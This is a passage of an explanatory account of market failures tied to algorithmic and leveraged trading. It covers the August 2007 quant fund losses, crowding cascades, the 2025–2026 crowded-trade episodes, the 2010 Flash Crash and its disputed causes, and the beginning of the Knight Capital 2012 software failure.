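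The 1.38% daily return for 1995 is hypothetical, because the calculation leaves out trading costs and requires daily trades in 4,781 shares. The decline in returns matters more than their level, and Khandani and Lo attribute it to more competition, better technology and calmer markets, among other things. Hedge funds in the two relevant categories managed over $160 billion at the start of 2007, a record. Investors still expected the old returns, so managers borrowed more to deliver them. The 8:1 leverage ratio that Khandani and Lo assume for August 2007 comes from the 2006 row of this table. It is an estimate of the leverage funds needed, because Khandani and Lo had no data on actual borrowing, though they later wrote that ratios from 4:1 to 10:1 were common.

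### The week, day by day

| Day | Simulated return, unleveraged | Simulated return at 8:1 |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 August | about +0.5% | about +2% |
| Tuesday 7 August | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 August | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 August | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 August | +5.92% | +23.67% |
| Whole week | −0.43% | −1.72% |

(Monday's figures follow from the totals for the week.)

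Without leverage, the strategy lost 6.85% over three days, 7.6 times its usual variation over such a period. At 8:1 leverage, the loss was more than a quarter of the fund's capital. The S&P 500 fell 2.95% on Thursday, but that cannot explain the losses on the two days before. The strategy regained most of the money on Friday.

A fund at 8:1 leverage with enough cash and patience to keep its positions all week would therefore have lost about 1.7%. Many funds instead cut their positions on Wednesday and Thursday, either because their own rules required it or because they had hit limits set by their lenders. If the 8:1 fund had halved its positions on Wednesday night, it would have taken half of Thursday's loss and half of Friday's gain, and finished the week down about 7.8%. Khandani and Lo describe the risk-cutting as "both prudent and, unfortunately, disastrous", because so many managers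 did it together and pushed prices further against themselves.

Friday's rebound is the best evidence that the losses came from selling pressure, since prices would have stayed down if the sellers had known something bad about these companies. The losses by company size also support this explanation. Over the three days, the strategy lost 9.33% in the fourth-smallest tenth of companies, compared with 6.85% overall. Such funds probably do most of their trading in mid-sized companies, because the largest offer them little profit and the smallest are too hard to trade in bulk.

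The strategy had also shown no visible damage in August 1998, when Russia defaulted on its bonds and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, which held large leveraged bond positions, suffered ruinous losses. Khandani and Lo suggest that by 2007 more firms ran both credit and share portfolios, and that the share strategies held more money and borrowed more heavily. A loss in credit could then force firms to sell shares.

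### Two unwinds, timed to the hour

Daily prices give only a rough idea of when the selling started. In a follow-up with the same title, Khandani and Lo (2008; journal version 2011) examined about 805 million individual trades from July to September 2007.

They built five portfolios of the kind a quant might hold. For each, they ranked the companies in the S&P 1500 index by one trait, such as book value relative to share price or recent growth in earnings. The portfolio owned the top tenth and sold short the bottom tenth. If quants were closing portfolios like these, trading should have been unusually heavy in shares at either extreme of the rankings, and it was. In early August the five rankings together accounted for more than 10% of the differences in trading activity between shares, far more than at any time in the first half of the year.

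Khandani and Lo used five-minute returns on the five portfolios to work out when the selling happened. On Wednesday 1 August, the portfolios that favoured companies with high book values or earnings relative to price dropped abruptly from 10:45 a.m., while the other three rose slightly. That episode was over by 11:30. A longer one lasted from the market's opening on Monday 6 August until about 1:00 p.m., with the strongest pressure among financial companies. The 2007 paper had dated the start of the losses a day too late because the daily simulation shows a small gain on that Monday.

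These times come from unusual price movements, not from records of anyone's orders, and a portfolio's signature depends on which traits the researchers chose to test. Still, 45 minutes of odd behaviour in several portfolios at once is hard to attribute to chance, and it happened five days before the losses that made the news.

To study the supply of liquidity, Khandani and Lo simulated a simple market maker. Every five minutes it bought the tenth of shares that had just done worst and sold short the tenth that had just done best. It made money steadily in July and lost a little on Monday 6 and Tuesday 7 August. On Wednesday it lost an average of 0.19% on each five-minute trade, about twelve times its normal day-to-day variation. Holding each position for an hour more than tripled the loss.

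One explanation is that market makers pulled out from 8 August. The New York Stock Exchange required its official market makers, the specialists, to keep dealing in bad conditions. But by 2007 hedge funds with fast programs supplied much of the liquidity, and they could stop whenever they liked. Two days of losses gave them good reason to. Staying could be very profitable. A portfolio of the day's losers, bought at the close on 8 August and held for five days, returned 8.2% without leverage.

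The evidence for this withdrawal is weaker than the evidence for the selling. Khandani and Lo argue partly by elimination that something else must have changed on Wednesday, because most signs of portfolio selling were high all week. But trading linked to recent price performance did jump that day, and a more hurried seller would also have produced losses for the simulated market maker. Their other evidence is a sudden rise in price impact, which they date to Friday 10 August, two days after the supposed exit. Liquidity had been getting worse well before that. By their estimate, a $5,000 trade on 26 July moved a share's price as much as a $353,000 trade had on 2 July. That comparison depends heavily on the formula they fitted, in which impact grows with the logarithm of the trade's size, but the direction is clear.

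### Nobody has identified the first seller

Khandani and Lo establish from public prices that one style of portfolio lost money while the wider market was calm, that there was unusual trading in the shares such portfolios would hold, and that the portfolios rebounded quickly. A large, hurried sale explains all three findings.

Khandani and Lo can only guess who sold and why. They favour the explanation that a firm with several kinds of investment, perhaps a bank's trading desk, lost money on mortgages and sold shares to raise cash, because shares were the easiest thing to sell. The timing fits, since firms take several business days after the end of a month to value their holdings, and many would have confronted July's credit losses in early August. But Khandani and Lo also describe a version without a forced seller, which would have produced the same price record. Several quant managers,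 nervous about the credit markets, could each have decided to borrow a little less without realizing how many others held the same shares.

In 2007, Khandani and Lo wrote that some people in the industry already knew why the funds had all lost money at once. A year later they withdrew that claim and said that even the firms directly involved may not have understood what was happening around them. Each firm knew its own trades and could see prices, but it could not see the other firms' portfolios.

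The funds held similar portfolios because they had found the same patterns in the same price histories and many used the same commercial software to control risk. They could have lost money together even if the patterns were right. Khandani and Lo imagine a popular strategy that follows a meaningless rule, owning every share with an odd identification number and selling short every share with an even one. If a large fund with this portfolio has to close its positions quickly, every other fund that follows the rule loses money, and so does anyone whose holdings happen to overlap with that fund's.

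### How one sale becomes many

Suppose ten funds hold the same $1 billion portfolio of shares, each with $125 million of its own capital, so leverage is 8. One fund sells its whole portfolio, which pushes the price of the shares down 0.5%.

The other nine each lose $5 million. As with the leveraged fund described earlier, each must sell *A* × *r* × (*L* − 1) to get its leverage back to 8, which here is $1 billion × 0.5% × 7, or $35 million. Together they sell $315 million, and the price falls by another 0.16%. That loss calls for sales of about $99 million, which take off another 0.05%, and so on. Each round is a fixed multiple of the one before:

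*n* × (*L* − 1) × *κP*

where *n* is the number of other funds, *P* is the size of each portfolio, and *κP* is the price fall from selling one of them. With nine other funds the multiple is 9 × 7 × 0.005 = 0.315. The rounds shrink quickly, and the whole fall comes to 0.5% / (1 − 0.315), or about 0.73%. If the multiple reaches 1, the rounds never shrink.

| Other funds with the same portfolio | Multiple at leverage 8 | Total fall at leverage 8 | Total fall at leverage 4 |
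|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| 9 | 0.315 | 0.73% | 0.58% |
| 19 | 0.665 | 1.49% | 0.70% |
| 25 | 0.875 | 4.00% | 0.80% |
| 29 | 1.015 | does not stop | 0.88% |

The first nine copies do little harm. Going from 19 to 25 raises the total fall from about 1.5% to 4%. At a leverage of 8, a 4% fall wipes out 32% of each fund's capital. No fund in this example has changed its portfolio or its borrowing, and none can tell from its own accounts which row of the table it is in.

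The size of the fall also depends on market makers. If half of the liquidity disappears and *κP* doubles to 1%, nine other funds are enough to cause a fall of 2.7%, nearly four times as much as before. Lenders can make the fall worse, because lowering the leverage limit from 8 to 7 forces each fund to sell $125 million even if the price has not moved. Khandani and Lo cite a similar argument by the economist Markus Brunnermeier about the wider credit crisis. He pointed out that expected mortgage losses were only about as large as the wealth lost when the US stock market drops 2% or 3%, and he attributed the damage to borrowers who had to sell as prices fell and lenders tightened their terms.

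This is a first-order illustration with invented round numbers. It assumes price impact is proportional to the amount sold, whereas studies find that it grows more slowly than that for large trades. It also assumes that every fund resets its leverage at once and exactly, and that its holdings stay about the same size throughout. The calculation is for a fund that only owns shares. When a market-neutral fund loses money, the shares it owns fall in value while its short positions grow, so its total positions hardly change and it has to cut them by *A* × *r* × *L*. With nine other funds, the multiple would then be 0.36 instead of 0.315.

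The table's biggest omission is buyers. In its last row, the price falls until every fund is bankrupt, which takes a 12.5% fall at a leverage of 8. In August 2007, buyers stepped in or the sellers finished, and prices were recovering by Friday. Khandani and Lo think the recovery was quick partly because these were listed shares with public prices. They suspect that losses would have been larger, and any recovery much slower, in privately traded contracts.

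Lower leverage would have made the whole group safer, as the last column shows. But a manager who borrows less than rivals earns less than they do in ordinary months, and investors notice. Khandani and Lo call this an "arms race" and doubt that managers could keep an agreement to borrow less unless someone enforced it.

### Measuring a crowd from outside

In the three-strategy model of Scholl and colleagues, crowding appears as the negative diagonal of the community matrix. The researchers can measure it directly because they know how much money is in every strategy. In real markets, people have to rely on indirect measures.

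One approach is to count the money in these funds. However, the database behind the $160 billion figure includes only funds that volunteer to be listed, and Khandani and Lo note that many of the funds in the August headlines were missing from it. Another approach is to check whether different kinds of hedge fund make and lose money at the same time. The correlation between the returns of multi-strategy funds and emerging-market funds rose from 7% in 1994–2000 to 52% between 2001 and mid-2007. This shows that the industry had become more connected, but it doesn't explain why.

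Similar returns can come from shared positions or from news that affects many companies alike. *Penalize the Common Trade* (2026), a paper on portfolios run by machine learning, works out when the strongest shared pattern in returns reveals a signal that many funds are following. Even then, it concludes, one needs data on what the funds hold before calling the pattern crowding. Source code could not replace that data, because two funds with quite different models can still make the same trades.

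Prime brokers, the banks that lend to hedge funds and handle their trades, see the funds' actual positions. But each broker sees only its own clients' positions and publishes them as averages.

Crowding sometimes has no visible effect when it is measured crudely. *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (2026) compares how rule-based strategies did in tests on past data with how they did after launch. It estimates crowding by counting the competing strategies launched in the same category and year, and strategies with many rivals did no worse than their peers. Timing mattered more, as strategies launched after a hot streak in their category did worse by over 3%, while those launched after the coldest spells improved slightly. Some of the decline that people attribute to crowding may therefore be due to bad timing. However, the number of launches is a poor measure of how much money follows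 each strategy or how far the holdings overlap. An average decline also differs from a sudden collapse, and the funds that lost money in August 2007 had already had falling returns for a decade.

### Summer 2025 and the crowded trades of 2026

Quant funds had another, quite different bad stretch from June to late July 2025. Goldman Sachs estimated that quantitative share funds lost 4.2% over the period, according to MSCI's *Unraveling Summer 2025's Quant Fund Wobble* (2025). The losses came in small, steady amounts over 38 trading days, while US shares rose about 8% and set records.

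Much of the loss came from short positions. Shares that many funds had sold short went up, and shares of companies with weak profits outperformed those of companies with strong profits. Reuters' *Quantitative hedge funds on track for worst month in five years* (2025), citing a Goldman note, reported that the funds were hurt as they tried to get out of crowded trades, particularly short ones. This is the 2007 mechanism in reverse, with each fund that bought back its shorts raising the price for the others. Individual investors buying riskier shares at the time probably added to the pressure.

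MSCI, which sells risk models and crowding measures to investors, found that shares with two unpopular traits, such as heavy short selling and large price swings, rose by more than the traits would predict separately. A fund betting against these shares would have underestimated its loss if it had added up its risks one by one. MSCI also measured how closely shares at the extremes of each trait had moved together over the previous 63 trading days. This correlation fell during the summer for four of the traits, which MSCI interprets as funds leaving crowded positions. It had no data on the funds' holdings and calls its account plausible.

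The 2025 recovery was also slower and less complete. In August 2007 the simulated strategy made back 86% of its three-day loss in one day. In the last week of July 2025, funds recovered about 30% of their losses for the month, according to Morgan Stanley figures in Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds pare back July losses after challenging summer* (2025). Khandani and Lo predicted in 2007 that any repeat in the near future would be milder, because managers now knew how crowded their strategies were. The summer of 2025 was milder, but it came 18 years later, too late to count as the near future, and the cause may simply be that nobody had to sell everything in a week.

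Crowded trades caused trouble again in 2026, this time for other kinds of hedge fund as well as the quants. From the pandemic to the end of 2025, there was no day on which human stock pickers, quant funds and multi-strategy funds all lost more than 0.8%, according to Goldman data in *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026). In 2026 there had been three such days by mid-October, and on the latest, the funds all held shares in companies linked to artificial intelligence. Investors had put money into several kinds of fund partly so that they would not all fall together.

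Hedgeweek's *Crowded trades trigger widespread hedge fund losses as October selloff extends* (2026), which draws on a Bloomberg report, lists October losses of 2.3% to 3.4% at three large multi-strategy firms and 33% at a specialist AI fund. Citadel's main fund gained 1.7%. Some market participants feared that forced sales would spread from technology shares to sound companies that the same funds owned, as had happened to quantitative funds in 2007. Many of the losing funds in 2026 relied on human judgement, so funds can suffer this kind of loss without automated trading if they hold the same assets with borrowed money.

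## What caused the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010?

On Thursday 6 May 2010, US share prices fell 5% to 6% in under five minutes and recovered most of the loss within about a quarter of an hour. No news explained either move. Nobody identified the first seller of August 2007, but this time regulators had the exchange's account records and soon found a large seller that had been trying to sell quickly.

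The staffs of the CFTC and the SEC released preliminary findings on 18 May and a final report on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. They blamed the crash on one large automated sale, the nervous market at the time, and the way other trading programs responded. Researchers have since proposed other causes, and US prosecutors have blamed a trader in London.

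### The timeline

Investors were already worried that a European government might default. By 2:30 p.m. the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, was down about 2.5%. Waiting orders to buy the E-mini had shrunk from about $6 billion in the morning to about $2.65 billion, according to *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a summary of the staff report in the futures-industry publication FOW.

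At 2:32 a mutual fund company, widely named in the press as Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect a portfolio of shares against further falls. The company used an execution program with the *Q* = *ηV* rule described earlier, where *η* was 9% and *V* was the market's volume over the previous minute. It set no price limit and no minimum time. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas a sale at least as large that the company had made within the previous year, partly by hand, took five hours.

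| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32:00 | The program starts selling. |
| 2:41–2:44 | HFTs sell about 2,000 contracts that they bought earlier. The E-mini falls about 3%. |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | HFTs trade over 27,000 contracts, many of them with each other. The price falls another 1.7%. |
| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts of buy orders are left, under 1% of the morning's depth. Trading stops. |
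| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon starts to rise. |
| 2:49 | Shares in the consulting firm Accenture, at $39.98 three minutes earlier, trade at one cent. |
| 2:51 | The program finishes. |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is roughly back where it was at 2:32. |

In the journal version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues quote the staff report but mistakenly mark 2:32 as Central time. Their own analysis of the fall begins at 1:32 p.m. Central, which is 2:32 p.m. Eastern.

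The five-second pause was automatic. Many investors leave stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price drops to a set level, and in a thin market one stop order can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system pauses trading when such a chain would move the E-mini by more than 6 index points, or a little over 0.5% at that day's prices. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The exchange then reopened the market with the same kind of auction it uses to open each day.

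### How volume sped up the selling

The program's rule treated trading volume as a sign of how much the market could absorb. But volume includes every trade, whoever ends up with the contract. If the program sells one contract to an HFT, which sells it to a second HFT, which sells it to a third, volume rises by three, even though no one who wants to keep the contract has bought it yet.

The staffs called this the "hot potato" effect. In the 14 seconds before the pause, HFTs accounted for about 49% of all trading but increased their net holdings by only about 200 contracts.

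The table shows the effect on the program with invented figures for two minutes.

| | First minute | Second minute |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts bought by people who keep them | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Contracts passed between fast traders | 4,000 | 34,000 |
| Total volume | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Program's sales in the following minute (9%) | 900 | 3,600 |
| Those sales as a share of lasting purchases | 15% | 60% |

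The program's sales quadruple, but the number of lasting buyers does not change. The extra sales lower the price, HFTs pass contracts around faster, and volume goes up again. A price limit would have broken this loop by stopping the program once the price fell too far, and a minimum time for the whole sale would also have broken it.

The loop was probably weaker than the 9% figure suggests. According to the staff's figures, HFTs traded nearly 140,000 contracts between 2:41 and 2:44, about a third of the total, so the whole market traded roughly 420,000. Nine percent of that is about 38,000 contracts, but the program sold only about 35,000 in the 13 minutes before the pause, so it must have been well behind its target. One reason is that the program based its sales on the previous minute's volume, so it lagged whenever volume was rising. In the table, it sells 900 contracts in the second minute,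 which is only 2.25% of that minute's volume.

The type of order may be another reason. Menkveld and Yueshen used the fund company's own trading data in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*. Kirilenko and colleagues report that the paper found half of the company's sell orders were limit orders, which may have had to wait for buyers. The data vendor Nanex had argued that the program never sent an order that traded immediately. If Nanex had been right, the program could hardly have pushed the price down by using up buy orders, though its offers would still have put pressure on the market.

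The burst of trading in 27,000 contracts ended one second before the pause, so most of the extra selling it triggered from the program came after the price had reached its lowest point. The earlier surge, between 2:41 and 2:44, had more time to speed up the program's selling while the price was falling.

### What the 16 fastest accounts did

Kirilenko and colleagues examined whether the HFTs acted differently in the crash. They identified the 16 HFT accounts by their behaviour on the three days before it, so an account that behaved unusually on 6 May would still count as an HFT. The group's share of volume fell from 34% on those three days to 29% on 6 May, when total volume more than doubled.

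The researchers sorted most other accounts by their end-of-day holdings. An account that traded at least ten contracts was a Fundamental Buyer if its net purchases were at least 15% of its volume, and a Fundamental Seller if its net sales were. Both groups were mostly institutions taking a position for longer than a day. The remaining accounts, the Opportunistic Traders, included firms that buy futures and sell the matching shares.

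The HFTs together never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the smaller market makers never held more than 1,500. Both groups bought as the price fell, but the program alone had 75,000 contracts to sell.

To describe the HFTs' trading pattern, the researchers related each second's change in the group's holdings to recent prices:

Δ*y*(*t*) = *α* + *φ*Δ*y*(*t* − 1) + *δy*(*t* − 1) + Σ *β*ᵢΔ*p*(*t* − *i*)

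*y* is the group's total position, Δ*y* is its change in one second, and Δ*p* is the price change in ticks (a tick is the smallest step the price can take, worth $12.50 per contract). The sum covers the current second and the 20 before it. The coefficient *δ*, which measures how quickly the group reduces its position, was about −0.005, so the HFTs shed about 0.5% of their position every second and would have halved it in a little over two minutes.

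Outside the crash, the HFTs sold about 31 more contracts in a second when the price fell by one tick than in a second when it did not move, while market makers bought about 15 more. During the 13 minutes of falling prices, the HFTs responded almost exactly as usual. But for each tick the price fell, the market makers bought only about one contract in the same second and sold about 11 a second later.

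The finding about the HFTs is imprecise. It covers only thirteen minutes, and the paper's margin of error allows for a response in the current second anywhere from 40% weaker to almost 50% stronger than normal. The equation also explains only about 2% of the second-by-second variation in the HFTs' holdings, so it could miss a good deal of unusual behaviour. Still, the size of their positions supports the same conclusion. In a 2014 draft of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that nobody could pick out 6 May from a chart of the HFTs' holdings with the dates and prices removed.

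The pattern did change after the pause. As prices recovered, the HFTs sold about 9 contracts for each tick the price rose, whereas they would normally have bought 31.

Trading as usual can still do harm when there are few buyers. The HFTs bought about 3,300 contracts early in the fall, then sold about 2,000 of them shortly before the pause by accepting whatever bids were left. The 2014 draft concludes that HFTs "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it". It bases this argument on trading just before a price drops. On the three earlier days, HFTs made 55% of the last 100 aggressive sales (those made by accepting a waiting bid) at the old price, compared with 34% of all aggressive sales.

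The draft illustrates this with a case where buy orders for 100 contracts are left at 1,000.00. HFTs sell 100 contracts to those buyers and immediately offer to buy 100 at 999.75. If the selling continues, they buy back a tick lower and make $1,250. If it stops, they can usually buy back at a similar price and lose little or nothing. Slower market makers are left holding contracts that have just lost value. Kirilenko and colleagues think this leads those market makers to keep smaller positions, so the market can absorb less when a big seller arrives. They couldn't measure the effect, because the CFTC closed academic access to the data after their first results came out. On 6 May, the HFTs' share of those last 100 sales fell to 39%, so by this measure they were less aggressive than usual. The journal version includes the same evidence but no longer concludes that HFTs contributed.

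The draft also reports that between 2:32 and the pause, Fundamental Sellers sold about 83,600 contracts net and Fundamental Buyers bought about 49,700 net, leaving a gap of about 34,000. HFTs and market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so Opportunistic Traders took most of the gap, about 31,000.

Some economists argue that because being ready to trade at every moment costs money, market makers keep only enough capacity for ordinary days, and an unusually large sale can crash the price even without news. The small positions of the HFTs and market makers fit this theory. But their capacity was just as small on 3, 4 and 5 May, when there was no crash, so the theory can explain why the price fell so far but not why it started to fall.

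### The exchange defends the seller

On 1 October 2010, the day after the staff report came out, CME Group, which owns the exchange, defended the fund company's sale as a legitimate hedge. It pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume. In the three and a half minutes before the low, when the price fell fastest, the fund company made less than 5% of all sales. It sold more than half of its contracts while the price was rising.

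CME had an interest in this argument, since the staffs had traced the crash to its market. The first two figures also compare the sale with total volume, which includes contracts that fast traders passed back and forth. A fairer comparison is with other traders who sold and did not buy back. The seller regulators singled out made no purchases between 2:32 and 2:51, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, so it belongs among the Fundamental Sellers. Its 35,000 contracts were about 42% of their net sales before the pause.

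Subtracting the program leaves other Fundamental Sellers with net sales of about 48,600 contracts, against net purchases of 49,700 by Fundamental Buyers, so selling no longer exceeds buying. This doesn't show what would have happened without the program, because other traders would have behaved differently. Some of them bought or sold because the price had fallen.

CME's point about the recovery is harder to answer. After the pause, the program sold its remaining 40,000 contracts in under six minutes while the price was rising. It averaged more than 7,000 contracts a minute, up from about 2,600 before the pause. In the 23 minutes after the pause, Fundamental Sellers sold a net 110,000 contracts, and Fundamental Buyers bought almost exactly that many.

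A sale of that size and speed therefore need not crash the market if there are enough buyers. This weakens the idea that the program caused the crash on its own, but also shows the danger of a sell program with no price limit. The fund company's instructions were the same at 2:44, when buyers were disappearing, as at 2:48, when they had returned.

Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, mostly agree with the regulators. Unlike Kirilenko and colleagues, they had data on every order that appeared in the public part of the E-mini order book. They compared the crash with the same hour on 9 August 2011, another nervous day, when the exchange handled a record number of messages. Apart from the sudden plunge, the price followed a similar path on both days, so a nervous market and heavy message traffic are probably not enough to cause a crash.

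They also built a simulation in which a large sale, in conditions like those of 6 May, produces a crash without any news. The simulated risk of a crash depends on how many fast traders are using up waiting orders relative to the number of long-term traders. The simulation shows that the staff's explanation could work, but other explanations might produce the same price path, as Aldrich and colleagues acknowledge.

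### From futures to shares

The Opportunistic Traders who bought E-mini contracts as the price fell probably sold the SPY fund or stocks in the S&P 500, passing the selling pressure on to the stock market. SPY fell by about 6% in the four and a half minutes before the pause.

A second crisis began in individual shares just as the E-mini was about to recover. Prices had moved so far that many firms' trading systems paused automatically, and people had to decide whether to switch them back on. According to FOW's summary, they told regulators they worried that the price data might be wrong, or that the exchanges might cancel some of the day's trades and leave a firm that had bought one thing and sold another with only one of the two positions. Some feared that a catastrophe had happened that they had not yet heard about.

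So many firms stopped trading at the same time that some shares had almost no buyers. To satisfy a formal duty to quote a price at all times, some market makers had placed "stub quotes" at absurd prices, such as one cent, that they never expected anyone to trade at. Sell orders from small investors, many of them stop orders, reached these quotes. Accenture shares sold for a cent, and a share of Apple sold for almost $100,000.

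Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40. The exchanges cancelled these trades that evening, but sales at half the 2:40 price stood because they fell short of the 60% threshold. But more than 98% of the shares traded in those 20 minutes changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 prices.

The E-mini's pause applied to everyone in that market at once and ended with an auction, whereas the firms' own pauses began at different times and no mechanism brought buyers back together. Regulators introduced pauses for individual shares within weeks.

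Menkveld and Yueshen think the link between markets failed. Normally, arbitrage lets a seller in one market reach buyers in all the others. If arbitrageurs stop trading, the seller can reach only local buyers, and the price has to fall further to attract them. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen says that prices of the same shares on different exchanges drifted apart just before the crash, and that the shares where this happened first were the first to crash. At the worst point, a trader could buy the E-mini for over 1% less than the price at which they could sell SPY, a large gap for two products that track the same index. Yueshen and Menkveld estimate that the fund company lost between $98.6 million and $229.8 million by selling at such poor prices, about 2.4% to 5.6% of the value of its sale.

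Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive". The broken link may instead be a result of the crash that then made it worse, because an arbitrageur who expects some trades to be cancelled has good reason to stop when prices fall very fast. The link also can't have been broken for the whole fall, since Opportunistic Traders took on about 31,000 E-mini contracts before the pause. Madhavan (2012), in *Exchange-Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash*, finds that how much trading was split between venues helps to explain the extreme price moves, but this may be more relevant to the second crisis, in individual shares, than to what set off the first.

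Late data may have made the crash worse. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of some SPY trades arrived later and later from about the time the crash began, so traders who relied on them saw old prices. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the rules required the reports to be labelled as late, and prices began to recover immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because they couldn't trust the data and returned once they could tell which reports were old. Or the reporting systems may have fallen behind because of heavy trading, making the delay a symptom of the crash rather than a cause. The CFTC and SEC staffs thought delays were not the main factor.

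The usual explanation of the recovery, given by the staffs and CME, is that the five-second pause gave buyers time to return. But the late labels appeared shortly after the pause, so we can't tell from timing alone whether the pause or the labels helped, or whether the price had simply fallen far enough to attract buyers.

### Navinder Sarao's fake orders

In 2015 the CFTC and the US Department of Justice accused Navinder Sarao, who traded futures from London, of contributing materially to the crash. They said he had placed large E-mini sell orders that he did not intend to fill, a form of manipulation called spoofing. Such orders make it look as if many people want to sell, and may persuade others to sell first. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in November 2016. In January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement.

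The plea establishes that Sarao broke the law, but not that he caused the crash. The case that he did rests mainly on expert analysis. Terrence Hendershott, an economist who gave evidence for the CFTC, suggested that the imbalance Sarao's orders created may have been partly responsible.

Aldrich and colleagues tested the idea before Sarao's plea. They found that sell orders greatly outnumbered buy orders in the hour before the crash, but only at prices well away from the best ask, as they would expect from Sarao's orders. On several other days they checked, imbalances that far from the best price had little or no relationship to later price changes, and any effect they found was tiny.

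Aldrich and colleagues could not entirely rule out Sarao as a cause of the crash. Some firms may have run programs that watched for imbalances deep in the order book and stopped buying because of his orders, but only those firms know. However, prosecutors accused Sarao of using such orders consistently, and his trading on other days did not end in a crash. Aldrich and colleagues argue that even if the crash would not have happened without him, neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen it.

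### A disputed warning sign

Traders call order flow toxic when market makers keep losing money to better-informed customers. A market maker who notices this will quote worse prices or leave the market. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2010), in *The Microstructure of the ‘Flash Crash’*, argue that this happened on 6 May, and that the crash might have been avoided if the firms supplying liquidity had stayed.

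Easley and colleagues used a measure called the Volume-Synchronized Probability of Informed Trading, or VPIN. To compute it, they divided trading into batches of equal volume, estimated how much of each batch buyers and sellers had each started, and averaged the imbalance over recent batches. If sellers started 700 trades in a batch of 1,000 and buyers started 300, the imbalance is 400/1,000, or 0.4. They found that VPIN had been rising for hours and even days before the crash. They proposed a financial contract based on VPIN so that market makers could protect themselves against toxic order flow and would have less reason to leave the market.

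Andersen and Bondarenko reach almost the opposite conclusion in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*. They find that VPIN predicts short-term volatility poorly and that it reached its record high only after the crash. They attribute most of its apparent predictive power to a mechanical link with trading intensity. Easley and colleagues replied in 2014 that this was incorrect, and that Andersen and Bondarenko had attacked a method Easley's group did not advocate.

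A measure that peaks after a crash is not much use as a warning. VPIN also depends on how the researcher estimates which trades came from buyers and which from sellers, and it cannot show that the sellers had private information. The fund company's one-sided sale would raise a measure of imbalance, but the company was hedging against widely reported risks. As in August 2007, the rapid recovery counts against the idea that sellers had secret bad news, although a market maker would still have lost money to them.

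### What researchers agree on

Hardly anyone thinks that news about companies or the economy caused the plunge. Researchers broadly accept that buy orders in the E-mini were thinning out well before 2:32, that selling then far exceeded buying by traders who meant to keep their positions, and that HFTs and market makers were willing to take on only a small part of the excess. Most critics of HFTs accuse them of making the fall worse, not of starting it.

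None of these accounts requires a program to have malfunctioned. The fund company's program sold as instructed, the HFTs kept their positions as small as on any other day, and many firms' systems paused because they were built to do so when prices moved too far. These choices were reasonable for each firm, except possibly the decision to sell $4.1 billion without a price limit, but together they were very bad for anyone who had to sell at 2:45.

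The disagreement is about which factors were necessary for the crash. Settling it would require simulating the afternoon without the fund company or without Sarao, but nobody has the code of the programs that were trading. Most researchers also can't access the account-level records, and Kirilenko and colleagues warned in their 2014 draft that others would probably never be able to check their results independently.

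## How did Knight Capital lose $460 million in 45 minutes?

On 1 August 2012, a program at the trading firm Knight Capital turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in the 45 minutes after the market opened. Knight lost over $460 million on the resulting positions. Nobody at the firm wanted the program to do this, whereas most programs in the Flash Crash did what their owners had built them to do.

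Knight was a market maker that filled orders for brokers serving small investors, and it accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The most detailed account of its failure is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

### Old code on one server

In July 2012 Knight was preparing for the Retail Liquidity Program, a new system at the New York Stock Exchange for trading small investors' orders. The SEC approved the program on 3 July, and it opened on 1 August. That day the exchange also issued three other changes to its trading rules, according to *In Knight Capital fiasco, a flurry of rule changes* (Gandel, 2012). Firms had little time to adapt their software, but the SEC did not blame the deadline for Knight's failure, and two of the mistakes behind it were many years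 old.

Knight had to change its order router, a program called SMARS, which took each customer's "parent" order and sent smaller "child" orders to wherever shares were available. SMARS still contained the code for Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg originally had a counter that added up the shares traded and stopped the child orders once the parent order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code so that another application could use it, but did not retest Power Peg afterwards.

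For the new exchange program, Knight's programmers reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker attached to an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. They meant to delete Power Peg at the same time, so that "yes" would start the new code instead. From 27 July, Knight copied the new code to its eight SMARS servers in stages, but a technician missed one. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check.

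Suppose a customer wanted 300 shares. On the seven updated servers, the router bought 300 and stopped. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept buying after 300 because it no longer had a working counter. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customer's order had been filled but did not send this information to the router.

The 212 orders produced an average of about 19,000 trades each, typically of around 100 shares, and together generated nearly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and short about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. Its buying had raised the prices of the first group and its selling had lowered the prices of the second, so it lost about 7% of the positions' value when it closed them.

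Knight would probably have avoided the accident if it had deleted Power Peg in 2003, retested it in 2005, chosen a new flag or checked the eighth server.

### Warnings and limits that did not stop the router

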